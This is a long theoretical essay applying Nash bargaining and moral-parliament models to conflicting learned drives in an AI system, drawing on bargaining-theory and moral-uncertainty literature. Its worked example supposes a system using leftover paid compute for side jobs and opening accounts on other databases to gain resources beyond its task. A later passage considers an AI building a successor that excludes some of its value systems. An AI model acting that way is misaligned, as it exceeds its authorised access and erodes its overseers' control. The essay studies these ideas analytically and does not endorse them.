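# The Disagreement Point in Nash Bargaining Among an AI's Drives

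## Drives, moral parliaments and the Nash bargaining rule

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the list of payoffs the parties would get if they reached no agreement. Economists use it to study bargaining between employers and unions, or between two countries that trade. It can also help model an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose training has left it with several conflicting tendencies. In that model, the system's behaviour is a settlement among the tendencies, and the settlement depends partly on the payoff each tendency would get without an agreement.

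Suppose a system processes a company's sales records overnight, and one night it finishes early with forty hours of paid computing time left. One learned tendency, the expansive drive, favours using those hours to run side jobs that earn credit for further computing time, or to open accounts on other databases. Both are cases of resource acquisition, which means gaining money, computing power, access or influence beyond what the assigned task needs. Another tendency, the careful drive, favours restraint and ranks returning the hours unused as the best outcome. A modest compromise is to recheck a few doubtful records and return the remaining hours, which stays within the system's existing means and suits both drives fairly well.

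### What the word "drive" claims

A drive is a learned tendency in an AI system to favour some outcomes over others, which a modeller treats as a bargainer with its own utility function. This function assigns each outcome a number according to how highly the drive ranks it. Calling a tendency a drive implies that it came from training rather than from code an engineer wrote, and that it ranks outcomes, and gambles between them, consistently. Consistency is a strong requirement. A habit that appears under some instructions, vanishes under others and reverses under a few more would have no utility function, so the mathematics below would not apply to it.

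A drive need not have feelings or an identifiable location in the network. The definition also leaves open whether real systems have lasting, separate drives at all, which matters later for the argument that divided systems will seek resources. In practice, people observe only what the whole system does. The careful drive never acts alone, so a researcher has to infer its utilities, and more than one pair of drives may fit the same record of behaviour.

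### The moral parliament

Philosophers have modeled one agent bargaining within itself, though for the different problem of how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, described an approach that he and his colleague Toby Ord were developing. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, date the idea to 2006. Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in numbers proportional to the probability that the person gives the theory. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

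Bostrom imagines a person who assigns 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the greatest sum of happiness. This person would live mostly selfishly but might give some of their income to research on existential risks. The utilitarian delegates can win that concession by giving up their influence on issues that matter less to them.

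Bostrom offered the parliamentary model as "a kind of metaphor". *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion, reproduces a comment in which he named some of its gaps. He had no rule for setting the agenda and no full account of which tactics, such as blackmail, the delegates must avoid. His voting rule is also odd, because the delegates bargain as though each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord prefer to choose the winner at random, with those probabilities.

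Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use bargaining without voting. They treat moral theories as players and apply the rule that Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived for two people who can gain by cooperating. A person's credence in a theory (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) determines how much weight the theory gets. In this preprint, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt ended up tentatively preferring a rival method, which averages each act's scores under all the theories, weighted by credence. The journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024), leaves open whether bargaining or one form of that method is better.

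*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a case that shows why bargaining appeals to philosophers. Jane wants to give away her savings and is equally torn between a theory on which extra births are good and one on which they are bad. If a representative of each theory spends half the money, one pays for fertility treatment, the other pays for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both theories rank malaria bed nets second best, well above nothing, so representatives who could strike a deal would spend the whole sum on bed nets. The modest compromise over the computing hours might play the same role as the bed nets.

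### From moral theories to drives

These philosophers write about people who are unsure about ethics. Replacing moral theories with drives goes beyond their work and changes what the parts of the model mean.

When a moral parliament is applied to an AI's drives, the strengths of the drives replace credences in moral theories. A person's credences have a familiar interpretation and sum to one across rival theories, but the strength of a drive has no standard meaning. It could be the share of past conflicts in which the drive prevailed or the amount of further training needed to remove it, and these two measures might well differ for the same system.

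Applying the rule to drives also changes its purpose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt ask what a morally uncertain person ought to do, whereas for drives the rule becomes a possible prediction of what a system will do. An ugly verdict counts against a norm, but a prediction fails only if the system behaves differently. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt can call the bargaining among theories "only metaphorical" because a norm does not require anything in the person's head to resemble a negotiation. A prediction requires some process inside the system whose results resemble those of a bargain. Nash assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. These assumptions are strong even for humans, and training does not guarantee that any of them holds between two drives.

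### Utilities and feasible options

Nash derived the numerical utilities his rule requires from preferences between lotteries. A lottery picks one option at random, with fixed probabilities. If a drive's worst option is assigned a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 10, then a middling option has a utility of 6 when the drive ranks it level with a lottery that has a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. The utility of any lottery is then the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The 0 and the 10 are arbitrary, because multiplying all of a drive's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the preferences they represent.

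With two drives, each option can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the expansive drive's utility on one axis and the careful drive's on the other. Lotteries between options fill in the straight lines between their points. The feasible set, which is everything the system could do or randomise over, is therefore convex, meaning a solid shape without dents. Its upper-right edge is the Pareto frontier. An option lies on the frontier if no other feasible option gives one drive more without giving the other less.

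### The Nash product

Write u₁ and u₂ for the two drives' utilities from an option, and d₁ and d₂ for their utilities at the disagreement point, or baseline for short. A drive's gain from the option is the difference between the two, u₁ − d₁ for the expansive drive and u₂ − d₂ for the careful one. Nash's rule looks only at admissible options, those that leave no drive worse off than the baseline does, and picks the one with the largest product of gains:

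(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

The Nash solution is the option, possibly a lottery, with the largest product of the two drives' gains. A third drive would add a third factor. Multiplying the gains favours balanced options, because the product is zero if either drive gains nothing.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt need a version in which some players count for more, so they raise each gain to a power:

(u₁ − d₁)ᵃ × (u₂ − d₂)ᵇ

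The exponents a and b are the bargaining weights, which are credences for moral theories and would be strengths for drives. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that, since xᵃ × xᵇ = xᵃ⁺ᵇ, one theory with a credence of 0.5 has the same effect as two identical copies with 0.25 each. This matters at least as much for drives, because researchers have no agreed way to count the tendencies in a trained model. If one researcher finds a single careful drive and another finds two identical halves of it, the weighted rule gives the same result in both cases, provided that the halves share the weight. The unweighted rule would count the careful drive's gain twice in the second case.

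Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and proved that only the product rule meets them all. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard list of four. Pareto optimality requires the settlement to lie on the frontier. Symmetry requires equal gains whenever the graph looks the same after the two bargainers swap places. Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill, and the weighted rule drops it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the settlement to stay the same if some of the options the bargainers passed over become unavailable. Scale invariance requires the same choice however anyone stretches or shifts a bargainer's utility numbers, so long as the baseline moves with them. Nash built this last condition into his account of utility, so he did not include it among his numbered axioms.

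In outline, the proof sets the baseline at zero and rescales each drive's utility so that the option with the largest product of utilities is at (1, 1). No feasible option can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1). So the feasible set fits inside a square that is symmetric about the diagonal and has one side along the line where the utilities add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would together select (1, 1). Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that (1, 1) is still the solution when the infeasible points are removed.

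### Why the drives need no common scale

Multiplying all the careful drive's gains by ten also multiplies every Nash product by ten, so the same option still has the highest product. A modeller therefore doesn't have to decide whether one unit of utility for the expansive drive equals one unit for the careful drive. That is fortunate, since it is hard to see how anyone would measure this.

This convenience has a drawback when there are only two options. In her lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers a person with 90 per cent credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally better than abstaining, and 10 per cent credence that it is seriously wrong. On her choice of baseline, Nash's rule yields a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of eating meat, and that chance would stay the same if the possible wrong were ten times as serious. If the rule is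 applied to an AI's drives, a careful drive may carry no more weight when one of two actions is catastrophic by its standard than when that action is only slightly bad.

Intensity starts to matter once there is a third option, because a drive's utilities then show how close the middle option comes to the drive's favourite. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three options with utilities of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) for two theories, and a baseline of (0, 0). The middle option wins whenever credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. A good compromise can therefore still win despite fairly large errors in the weights, which helps when the strengths of drives have to be guessed.

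### A small example

Suppose the system has only two plans for its leftover hours, and the baseline is zero for both drives. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Expansive drive's gain | Careful drive's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 24 |

Plan B wins, and mixing the plans does not improve on it. An even lottery between them gives average gains of 7.5 and 2.5, with a product of 18.75. Adding the gains would leave the plans tied at 10, and the ranking by sum would also depend on the scale of each drive's numbers. If the expansive drive's numbers were multiplied by ten, plan A would lead by 91 to 64 on the sum, while plan B would still lead by 240 to 90 on the product.

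If the expansive drive has a bargaining weight of 0.8 and the careful drive 0.2, the solution is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of plan A and a one-third chance of plan B, which gives average gains of 8 and 2. Under ordinary decision theory, a system that maximised a single utility function would never rank a lottery above both of the plans in it, because the lottery's utility is only an average of theirs. Randomising of this sort could therefore be a sign of a bargain, but many language models already pick their words partly at random, and an observer would struggle to tell the two kinds of randomness apart.

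Each figure in the table is measured from what the drive would get without a deal, a level the example simply assumed. Nash set zero at what each party expects if they don't cooperate. This is clear in his barter example, where two people who fail to trade keep the goods they came with. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found no obvious counterpart for moral theories, and concluded that we should select a baseline that makes the resulting theory satisfactory. Someone who wants to predict an AI system cannot choose on those grounds, but still has to decide where zero should be. If the system's drives strike no bargain, it might carry on with its current work, do nothing, or follow one drive picked by chance, or the people in charge of it might switch it off.

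## What it means for an AI's drives to fail to agree

The disagreement point is what each party gets without a deal. When an employer and a union fail to agree, the strike that follows shows what each side gets, but an AI system's drives leave no such record. A modeller therefore has to decide what the disagreement point represents before assigning numbers to it. Economists and philosophers have treated it as a forecast, as an entitlement and as a modelling choice.

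### Forecast, entitlement or modelling choice

The disagreement point can be read as a forecast of what would happen without an agreement. Esteban and Sákovics use this reading in a theory of bargaining where the settlement depends on how open conflict between the parties would end. They assign a disagreement point to each set of feasible outcomes, so it can change when the available options change. For the system with forty spare hours, a forecast might be that the hours would go to the next job in the queue if the drives didn't reach a settlement, which is a claim about behaviour that could be false.

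The entitlement reading comes from the arithmetic of Nash's rule, which credits each party with its baseline utility and then divides what remains. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, observe that subtracting the baseline has taken on "a distinctly moral significance", as if each party had a right to what it could get alone. They suggest a different ethic, which makes total payoffs as equal as possible without driving any group to walk away. It is hard to see why a learned tendency would have a right to anything. Developers could still grant it one by stipulating, for instance, that the careful drive must never do worse than it would under the modest compromise. Nash's rule excludes options that leave a drive below its baseline, so this would rule out every option the careful drive ranks below that compromise. The stipulation would be a design goal, and it would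 not help predict the behavior of a system built without it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the baseline as a modelling choice, because the bargaining among their moral theories is only a metaphor. One of their candidates, the anti-utopia point, gives every theory the utility of its own worst available option. Rival theories usually have different worst options, so no single act would produce that list of utilities, and the point could hardly be a forecast. The same would hold for the drives if returning the hours were the worst option for the expansive drive and opening new accounts were the worst for the careful drive, because the system cannot do both with the same hours.

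Treutlein (2023) faces the same difficulty in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The theory concerns agents that are too far apart to communicate, each of which takes its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. These agents do not bargain either, and Treutlein also judges baselines partly by the settlements that result from them.

A modeller who picks whichever baseline reproduces an AI system's past choices has only fitted a free parameter. The baseline becomes informative if it also predicts the system's choices in new situations.

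### Whether an AI's design could fix the baseline

When an AI system's tendencies conflict, something does happen inside it, unlike in a moral parliament, and in some designs a programmer could decide what. *Automated Parliaments* proposes an AI architecture modelled on a parliament. A program of that kind needs some rule for deadlock, if only a time limit, and a modeller could find the disagreement point in the code. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes the disagreement point as a fallback that "a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit". He is writing about systems of several agents, each trained on its own reward.

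A language model trained as a single network has no code for handling deadlock between its drives. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and software picks one. The model produces output whether or not its drives conflict, and no internal event marks the end of a negotiation. A prediction of what it would do if its drives failed to agree may therefore describe a situation that never visibly occurs.

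Researchers could still gather evidence on that claim by putting the system in many situations where its tendencies conflict and no good compromise exists, then checking whether it falls back on the same kind of behaviour in unrelated tasks. A sharper test would change only the fallback. Suppose the spare hours go to the next job in the queue whenever the system makes no decision. Experimenters could replace that job with one that the careful drive likes better and the expansive drive likes just as much. If the drives bargain from that baseline, the settlement should tend to shift towards the careful drive. A system that maximised a single utility function would keep its old choice unless the new job was the best option. If nothing shifted across many trials, that would count against this baseline or against the bargaining model as a whole.

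A reader commenting on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an online post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, suggests basing the disagreement point on observed bargaining failures, because nobody observes the conflicts that agreement prevents. For an AI system, those failures may be a misleading sample, since they would occur mostly in situations where no compromise was any good.

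### Impasse, breakdown and outside options

Even a forecast has to specify which kind of failure it describes. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two models in which the parties take turns making offers. The parties want to settle because they are impatient in one model, and because negotiations might collapse in the other. As these pressures become very small, both models lead to the Nash solution, but each needs its own disagreement point.

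*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) distinguishes three ways that parties can fail to agree. In an impasse, they negotiate for ever without reaching a deal. In a breakdown, an outside event ends the talks. A party may also leave to take its outside option, the best alternative available elsewhere. For striking workers, the impasse payoff is what they live on during the strike, the breakdown payoff is what they would have if the firm went bankrupt, and the outside option is a job with another employer.

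The system with spare hours could be at an impasse if it was still weighing its plans while the paid time ran out. A breakdown would occur if a scheduling program ended the run at an unpredictable moment. A drive has an outside option only if it can bring about some result without the other's cooperation. The careful drive would have one if it could make the system refuse the whole task.

In the breakdown model, offers and refusals lead to Nash's rule. Suppose two parties divide 10 units of utility, get nothing if talks collapse, and face a probability p of collapse after each refusal. Let x be the amount a party keeps when it makes the offer. If the other party refused and talks continued, it would make the next offer and keep x itself, so refusing is worth (1 − p)x to it. The first party has to offer that much, which gives x + (1 − p)x = 10, or x = 10/(2 − p). With a 10 per cent risk of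 collapse the proposer keeps 5.26, and with a 1 per cent risk it keeps 5.03. As the risk approaches zero, the split approaches 5 each, which is the Nash solution with the breakdown payoffs as the baseline.

When impatience and the risk of collapse both matter, Binmore and colleagues place a party's baseline at

q = λb / (λ + ρ)

where b is its breakdown payoff, λ is the rate at which breakdowns occur, ρ is the rate at which the party discounts delayed payoffs, and an impasse is worth zero. Its bargaining weight is proportional to 1/(λ + ρ). Suppose λ is 0.1 per hour and a breakdown is worth 2 to either drive. If the expansive drive's discount rate is 0.3 and the careful drive's is 0.1, their baselines are 0.5 and 1, and the careful drive has twice the weight. Patience therefore helps it in two ways. The formula also gives the strength of a drive a definite meaning, but only if researchers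 can measure how quickly a learned tendency discounts delay.

Outside options work differently from baselines. Suppose the two drives can divide 10 units in any way, both baselines are zero, and the careful drive can secure some amount by forcing a refusal. The table compares treating that amount as the careful drive's baseline with treating it as an outside option.

| Amount the careful drive can secure | Split if it is the baseline (careful / expansive) | Split if it is an outside option (careful / expansive) |
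|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| 3 | 6.5 / 3.5 | 5 / 5 |
| 6 | 8 / 2 | 6 / 4 |

If the careful drive has a baseline of 3, the other 7 units are split equally and it ends up with 6.5. If it instead has an outside option of 3, nothing changes, because it already gets 5 by settling. An outside option of 6 raises its share to exactly 6, because it would leave for anything less. The outside option therefore only sets a minimum for the drive's share, while any change in the baseline shifts the division. If each drive could get 6 by leaving, they would reach no agreement, because 10 units are not enough to give both of them 6.

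*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested this prediction on human bargainers. The prediction did well compared with the common practice of using outside options as disagreement payoffs. But it depends on the order of moves. In the version above, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. Binmore and colleagues report that if a party can leave as soon as the other side rejects its offer, as traders can on the telephone, there are several equilibria, some with a credible threat to leave. Nobody knows which order of moves, if any, resembles a conflict between learned tendencies.

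Vohra and Ray distinguish disagreement payoffs from outside options in a way that is easier to apply to an AI system. They write that a disagreement payoff results from inaction, whereas a party has to act to take up an outside option. If the system refuses whenever its drives cancel out, each drive's payoff from refusal is its disagreement payoff. If the careful drive can produce a refusal by itself, refusal is an outside option and only sets the minimum that drive will accept. An observer who saw the system refuse would not know which case applied.

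### Whether one drive could threaten another

The fallback has so far been fixed, but Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the parties choose it. Each party commits in advance to what it will do if talks fail, and the two commitments set the baseline from which the product rule picks a settlement. A party may therefore commit to something it would much rather not carry out. The game always has an equilibrium, a pair of commitments where neither party can do better by changing only its own, and every equilibrium leads to the same settlement.

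Treutlein gives an example in which such a threat leaves one player worse off than it would be without bargaining. When each player responds as well as it can to the other, both get 3, and from that baseline Nash's rule would select payoffs of 4 and 4. The second player can also make a hostile move that lowers the first player's payoff to −3 and its own to 2. If it commits to that move, the baseline becomes (−3, 2), and Nash's rule selects payoffs of 2.5 and 4.75, where the product of the gains, 5.5 × 2.75, is largest. The second player gains 0.75 from a threat it never carries out, and the first gets 0.5 less than its original 3.

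A threat like this works only if the party making it would carry it out. Binmore and colleagues doubt that people can often commit to this, since a party whose threat has failed usually does better by backing down. A learned habit might make commitment easier. If training has left a system with a habit of refusing the entire task whenever one part looks risky, the system refuses without calculating what it loses by refusing, so the habit has the effect of a commitment.

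Such a habit would still lack the purpose of a threat. In Nash's game, a party chooses its fallback to influence the other party. Ordinary training adjusts a network according to the output of the whole system, so there is no obvious reason for it to favour a fallback that improves one drive's position against another. It would also tend to penalise a destructive fallback whenever that fallback occurred. One that almost never occurred could survive by accident, but it would then just be part of the forecast of what the system does without agreement. Real threats are more plausible in a system of separate agents with separate rewards, because training could favour an agent whose fallback made the others concede.

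Diffractor points out in a post that one bargaining rule gives everyone a reason to invent nastier weapons, even if nobody ever uses them. Under this rule, each side's fallback is the strategy that maximises its own payoff minus its opponent's, and the two then split the surplus equally. Suppose one player acquires a move that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. The fallback is now a loss of $1,000 for the victim and no change for the player with the weapon, so splitting the surplus means the victim pays $500.

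Diffractor's tentative remedy is to require the fallbacks to form an equilibrium of the game without bargaining, so that each party's fallback is its best response to the other's. Each party would then want to carry out its stated fallback if bargaining failed. This fits the forecast reading well, but a game often has many equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. One reader objected that a party free to choose any policy might do well to commit to a harsh one. Treutlein thinks rational agents should not give in to coercion, and so should not use a threatened outcome as the baseline for measuring their gains.

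### Agreements among only some of the drives

With three or more drives, two may agree without the rest. Suppose the system also has a thorough drive that favours rechecking as many sales records as possible. The thorough and careful drives might settle on a long recheck and ignore the expansive drive. If all three drives failed to agree, the expansive drive would then be left with whatever the other two had settled on.

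A drive that stays out of an agreement while the others cooperate may do better or worse than it would if nobody agreed. Vohra and Ray describe three countries that can each pay to cut pollution, with the benefits going equally to all three. If the countries are alike, each gets about 3.46 from a treaty among all three. A country that leaves gets about 3.50, because the other two still find it worthwhile to cooperate and it benefits from their cuts. Each country therefore has a reason to leave, and the treaty fails even though it produces the largest total benefit. In one of Treutlein's examples, the outsider loses instead. With no cooperation the payoffs are 5, 5 and 15, but if the first two players cooperate, they get 8 each and the third player's payoff falls to 5 or less. A baseline of (5, 5, 15) therefore credits the third player with a payoff it would lose if the other two cooperated,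 which they gain by doing.

The argument from alternating offers gives little guidance here. Binmore and colleagues report a three-player version by Shaked in which a proposal needs every player's acceptance. If a payoff one round later is worth at least half as much as the same payoff now, any division can be an equilibrium outcome.

Vohra and Ray extend Nash's rule to account for groups that could break away. They still subtract each individual's disagreement payoff, and they use what a group could obtain on its own only to rule out settlements the group would reject. Suppose three drives share 12 units of utility and each has a baseline of zero, so Nash's rule gives each drive 4. If the careful and thorough drives could secure 6 units together, nothing changes, because they already have 8. If they could secure 10 and share them in any way, the solution becomes 5 for each of them and 2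 for the expansive drive. Raising the baseline of each drive in the pair to 5 would be a mistake, because it would leave the expansive drive with only two-thirds of a unit.

All of an AI's drives act through the same system, unlike countries in a treaty, which still control their own factories if they leave. Two drives can therefore break away only if together they can determine what the system does. If any two of three drives can do that, the situation resembles a majority vote over how to divide one unit. Garrido-Merchán calculates that a division is safe from a breakaway only if each pair receives at least 1 in total. Adding the three requirements together counts every drive twice, so the three drives would need 1.5 units between them, and only 1 exists. Vohra and Ray's theory avoids this problem by requiring a breakaway pair to follow Nash's rule as well, which means splitting its unit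 equally. Two drives then take half each and the third gets nothing, but the theory doesn't determine which drive loses.

In the online discussion of the parliamentary model, one participant described a related problem called "ensemble stability". Suppose an AI combines several value systems by something like voting, and it is building a more powerful successor. It could give the successor only some of those value systems. Those included would vote in favour, and if they had enough votes, the others would disappear for good. The participant reported that two workshops had failed to find a voting system that reliably prevents this. The alternative was a special rule for building successors, which would need a definition of "successor" without loopholes. Another participant suggested that the value systems' delegates could agree in advance never to support such a proposal, but thought some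 might refuse if they expected a chance to lock the others out first.

Nash's rule would block a successor built without one of the drives if that drive's baseline was higher than anything it could expect from the successor. That protection disappears if the other drives can build the successor on their own.

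## How the disagreement point changes the option Nash bargaining picks

Changing the disagreement point can change the Nash solution even if the drives' options and utilities stay the same. For example, suppose the system with forty spare hours has four plans. The utilities are fictional.

| Plan | Expansive drive | Careful drive |
|---|---|---|
| Seize resources alone | 14 | 0 |
| Acquire resources and share | 10 | 6 |
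| Modest compromise | 6 | 8 |
| Careful drive's own plan | 2 | 9 |

If the expansive drive seizes resources alone, the system runs side jobs, opens new accounts and spends all the proceeds on what that drive favours. If the drives share, the system spends part of the credit it earns on things the careful drive values, such as backups of the sales records. Below, "acquisition" means this shared version. The modest compromise is unchanged, and the careful drive's own plan is to return all the hours.

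The system can also choose by lottery. All four plans lie on the Pareto frontier. At each step down the table, the expansive drive loses 4 units, while the careful drive gains 6, then 2, then 1.

Acquisition is on the frontier only because the careful drive values it fairly highly. An even lottery between seizing resources and the modest compromise gives the expansive drive an average utility of 10 and the careful drive 4. If the careful drive valued acquisition at less than 4, it would prefer this lottery and the expansive drive would be indifferent, so Nash bargaining could not pick acquisition from any baseline. The example therefore assumes that sharing makes extra resources attractive to both drives, which may not be true of a real system.

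With a baseline of zero for both drives, the products for the four plans are 0, 60, 48 and 18. Nash bargaining picks acquisition, and no lottery has a product above 60.

### Options that fall below the baseline

The disagreement point excludes every inadmissible option. It also affects bargaining strength. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that a party with little to gain from an agreement has a stronger position.

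Raising the careful drive's baseline from 0 to 7, while leaving the expansive drive's at 0, rules out both seizing resources and acquisition, because each would now leave the careful drive worse off than no deal. The Nash solution becomes a lottery with a three-quarters chance of the modest compromise and a one-quarter chance of the careful drive's own plan.

A lottery can be admissible even if it includes a plan that is not, because admissibility depends on average utilities. Suppose both baselines are 7. Acquisition gives the careful drive only 6, and the modest compromise gives the expansive drive only 6, so neither plan is admissible by itself. But a lottery with a three-eighths chance of acquisition and a five-eighths chance of the compromise gives the drives averages of 7.5 and 7.25, and it is the Nash solution. If the lottery selects acquisition, the careful drive does worse than it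 would with no deal. A high baseline therefore protects a drive only on average, and the bargain holds only if the drive that loses the lottery cannot back out afterwards.

If the baselines are high enough, no plan or lottery meets them both, and the system does whatever the disagreement point represents. This happens with baselines of 9 for the expansive drive and 7 for the careful drive.

Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* describes a tool in which this happens often. The research organisation built the software to divide a charitable budget among projects on behalf of several moral worldviews. By default, worldviews that fail to agree each spend their own share as they like, and the tool finds bargains only "somewhat rarely". As a rule of thumb, Rethink Priorities expects a compromise only on a project that each worldview finds at least half as promising as its favourite. The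 rule makes sense for two worldviews with equal shares and no interest in each other's favourite project. If value rises in proportion to spending, each already gets half of what its favourite could achieve with the whole budget, so pooling the money on another project benefits both only if each thinks that project is more than half as good as its favourite.

The baseline was much lower in Jane's choice between fertility treatment and contraception because the two halves of her money cancelled out, so bed nets only had to be better than nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues also describe a version in which she is torn between deworming pills and local soup kitchens. Those charities don't interfere with each other, so each half of the money keeps its value. If value is again proportional to spending, the two theories' representatives would switch to a third charity only if each judged it more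 than half as good as their own first choice.

### Gains and losses in proportion

An admissible option can also lose because a change in the baseline alters how much each drive's gains and losses count. Let g₁ = 10 − d₁ and g₂ = 6 − d₂ be the two drives' gains from acquisition, and suppose both are positive. Now replace acquisition with a lottery that has a probability q of the modest compromise. The expansive drive's average gain falls by 4q and the careful drive's rises by 2q, so the product is

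(g₁ − 4q) × (g₂ + 2q) = g₁g₂ + (2g₁ − 4g₂)q − 8q²

If 2g₁ is greater than 4g₂, a small enough q increases the product. Otherwise every q above zero reduces it. Acquisition therefore beats every lottery with the compromise exactly when 2g₁ ≤ 4g₂. Dividing both sides by g₁g₂ gives the test

4 / g₁ ≥ 2 / g₂

The test compares two fractions. The first is the 4 extra units of utility the expansive drive gets from acquisition rather than the compromise, divided by that drive's total gain from acquisition. The second is the 2 units the careful drive loses by accepting acquisition, divided by its own gain there.

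With both baselines at zero, the expansive drive's fraction is 0.40 and the careful drive's is 0.33, so Nash bargaining picks acquisition. Raising the careful drive's baseline leaves its loss at 2 units but shrinks its gain, so its fraction rises. The table shows the effect of raising that baseline while the expansive drive's stays at zero.

| Careful drive's baseline | Its loss divided by its gain | Nash solution | Utilities (expansive / careful) |
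|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | Acquisition | 10 / 6 |
| 1 | 0.40 | Acquisition | 10 / 6 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 75% acquisition, 25% compromise | 9 / 6.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% acquisition, 50% compromise | 8 / 7 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25% acquisition, 75% compromise | 7 / 7.5 |
| 5 | 2.00 | Compromise | 6 / 8 |

Raising the careful drive's baseline from 0 to 1 has no effect. Between 1 and 5, each extra unit of baseline gives the careful drive half a unit more and the expansive drive one unit less. A modeller may therefore need only a rough estimate of the baseline in some cases and a precise one in others. For any expansive baseline d₁ that leaves both drives a positive gain from acquisition, the careful drive's baseline d₂ has no effect as long as d₂ ≤ 1 + d₁/2.

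Acquisition also has to beat the plan on its other side, in which the expansive drive seizes resources alone. That plan would give the expansive drive 4 more units and the careful drive 6 fewer, so acquisition remains the solution if 4/g₁ is no greater than 6/g₂. With the expansive drive's baseline at zero, this condition fails once the careful drive's baseline drops below −9, and the settlement then includes some chance of the outcome the careful drive likes least. Acquisition is the solution when the careful drive's baseline is anywhere from −9 to 1.

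Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a geometric way to find the solution when there are only two options. A line through both options extends in each direction until one party gains nothing over its baseline. With equal weights, the solution is the midpoint of this line, or the nearest point to it that the parties can reach. For acquisition and the compromise, with baselines of 0 and 4, the line runs from (14, 4) to (0, 11). Its midpoint is (7, 7.5), which matches the table. If both baselines are zero, the midpoint is (11, 5.5), which lies beyond acquisition, so the solution is acquisition.

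If the system couldn't randomise, its choice would switch abruptly from one plan to another. With the expansive drive's baseline still at zero, acquisition would win if the careful drive's baseline was between −15 and 3, and the compromise would win if it was between 3 and 7.5. At exactly 3, both products are 30 and Nash's rule doesn't choose between the plans. An even lottery between them would have a higher product, 32, but this system couldn't use one. *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity* (Conley and Wilkie, 1989) studies bargaining without the convex feasible set that lotteries provide. That setting may be closer than the standard one to a system that always takes its highest-scoring action.

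The comparison without lotteries also shows why a low baseline weakens a drive. Suppose the expansive drive insists on acquisition, the careful drive insists on the compromise, and insisting risks ending with no deal. If both baselines are zero, the expansive drive gets 6 by conceding and 10 if its insistence succeeds, so it should accept a risk of up to 40 per cent. The careful drive would improve only from 6 to 8, so it should accept a risk of no more than 25 per cent. Raising the careful drive's baseline to 3 raises its limit to 40 per cent as well, which is why the two plans tie at that baseline. This story fits human negotiators, but two tendencies in a network may never face such a gamble, and for them it only helps to explain the arithmetic.

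The pattern in the table is fairly general. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, reports that under the best-known bargaining rules, a party's payoff rises if its baseline rises and the others stay fixed. (In the example, the payoff sometimes stays the same because the frontier has corners.) But other parties can gain too. If the system also had a thorough drive that slightly preferred the compromise to acquisition, a higher baseline for the careful drive could move the settlement towards the compromise and benefit both drives. *On the sensitivity matrix of the Nash bargaining solution* (2007) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for small increases in one party's baseline to benefit only that party.

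### Adding bargaining weights

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that maximising the weighted Nash product is the same as maximising the weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. A small change in a logarithm equals the proportional change in the quantity itself, so each drive's proportional gain or loss counts in proportion to its weight. If the expansive drive has weight a and the careful drive has weight b, the test becomes

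a × 4 / g₁ ≥ b × 2 / g₂

With both baselines at zero, acquisition beats every lottery between it and the compromise as long as the careful drive's weight, b, is at most 1.2 times the expansive drive's weight, a. If the weights sum to one, b can be as high as about 0.55. If b is twice a and the expansive drive's baseline is still zero, acquisition beats all these lotteries only when the careful drive's baseline is −4 or lower, compared with 1 or lower when the weights are equal.

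This is essentially a condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derived for two moral theories. In the terms used here, their condition is

a / b > (2 / g₂) × (g₁ / 4)

The stated condition is a strict inequality, but Nash bargaining also picks acquisition when the two sides are equal. With equal weights and baselines of 0 and 1, the Nash product for any lottery is 50 − 8q², which is largest when q is zero.

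Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concluded that bargaining doesn't always prevent "fanaticism", in which a theory that a person thinks very unlikely still determines what they do. The unlikely theory can win if disagreement would be far worse than either option for the more credible theory, but only slightly worse for the unlikely one. They add that the more credible theory's weak bargaining position explains this result, but that the explanation wouldn't reassure anyone who objects to fanaticism. They are unsure whether real cases meet the condition, partly because the answer depends on the choice of disagreement point.

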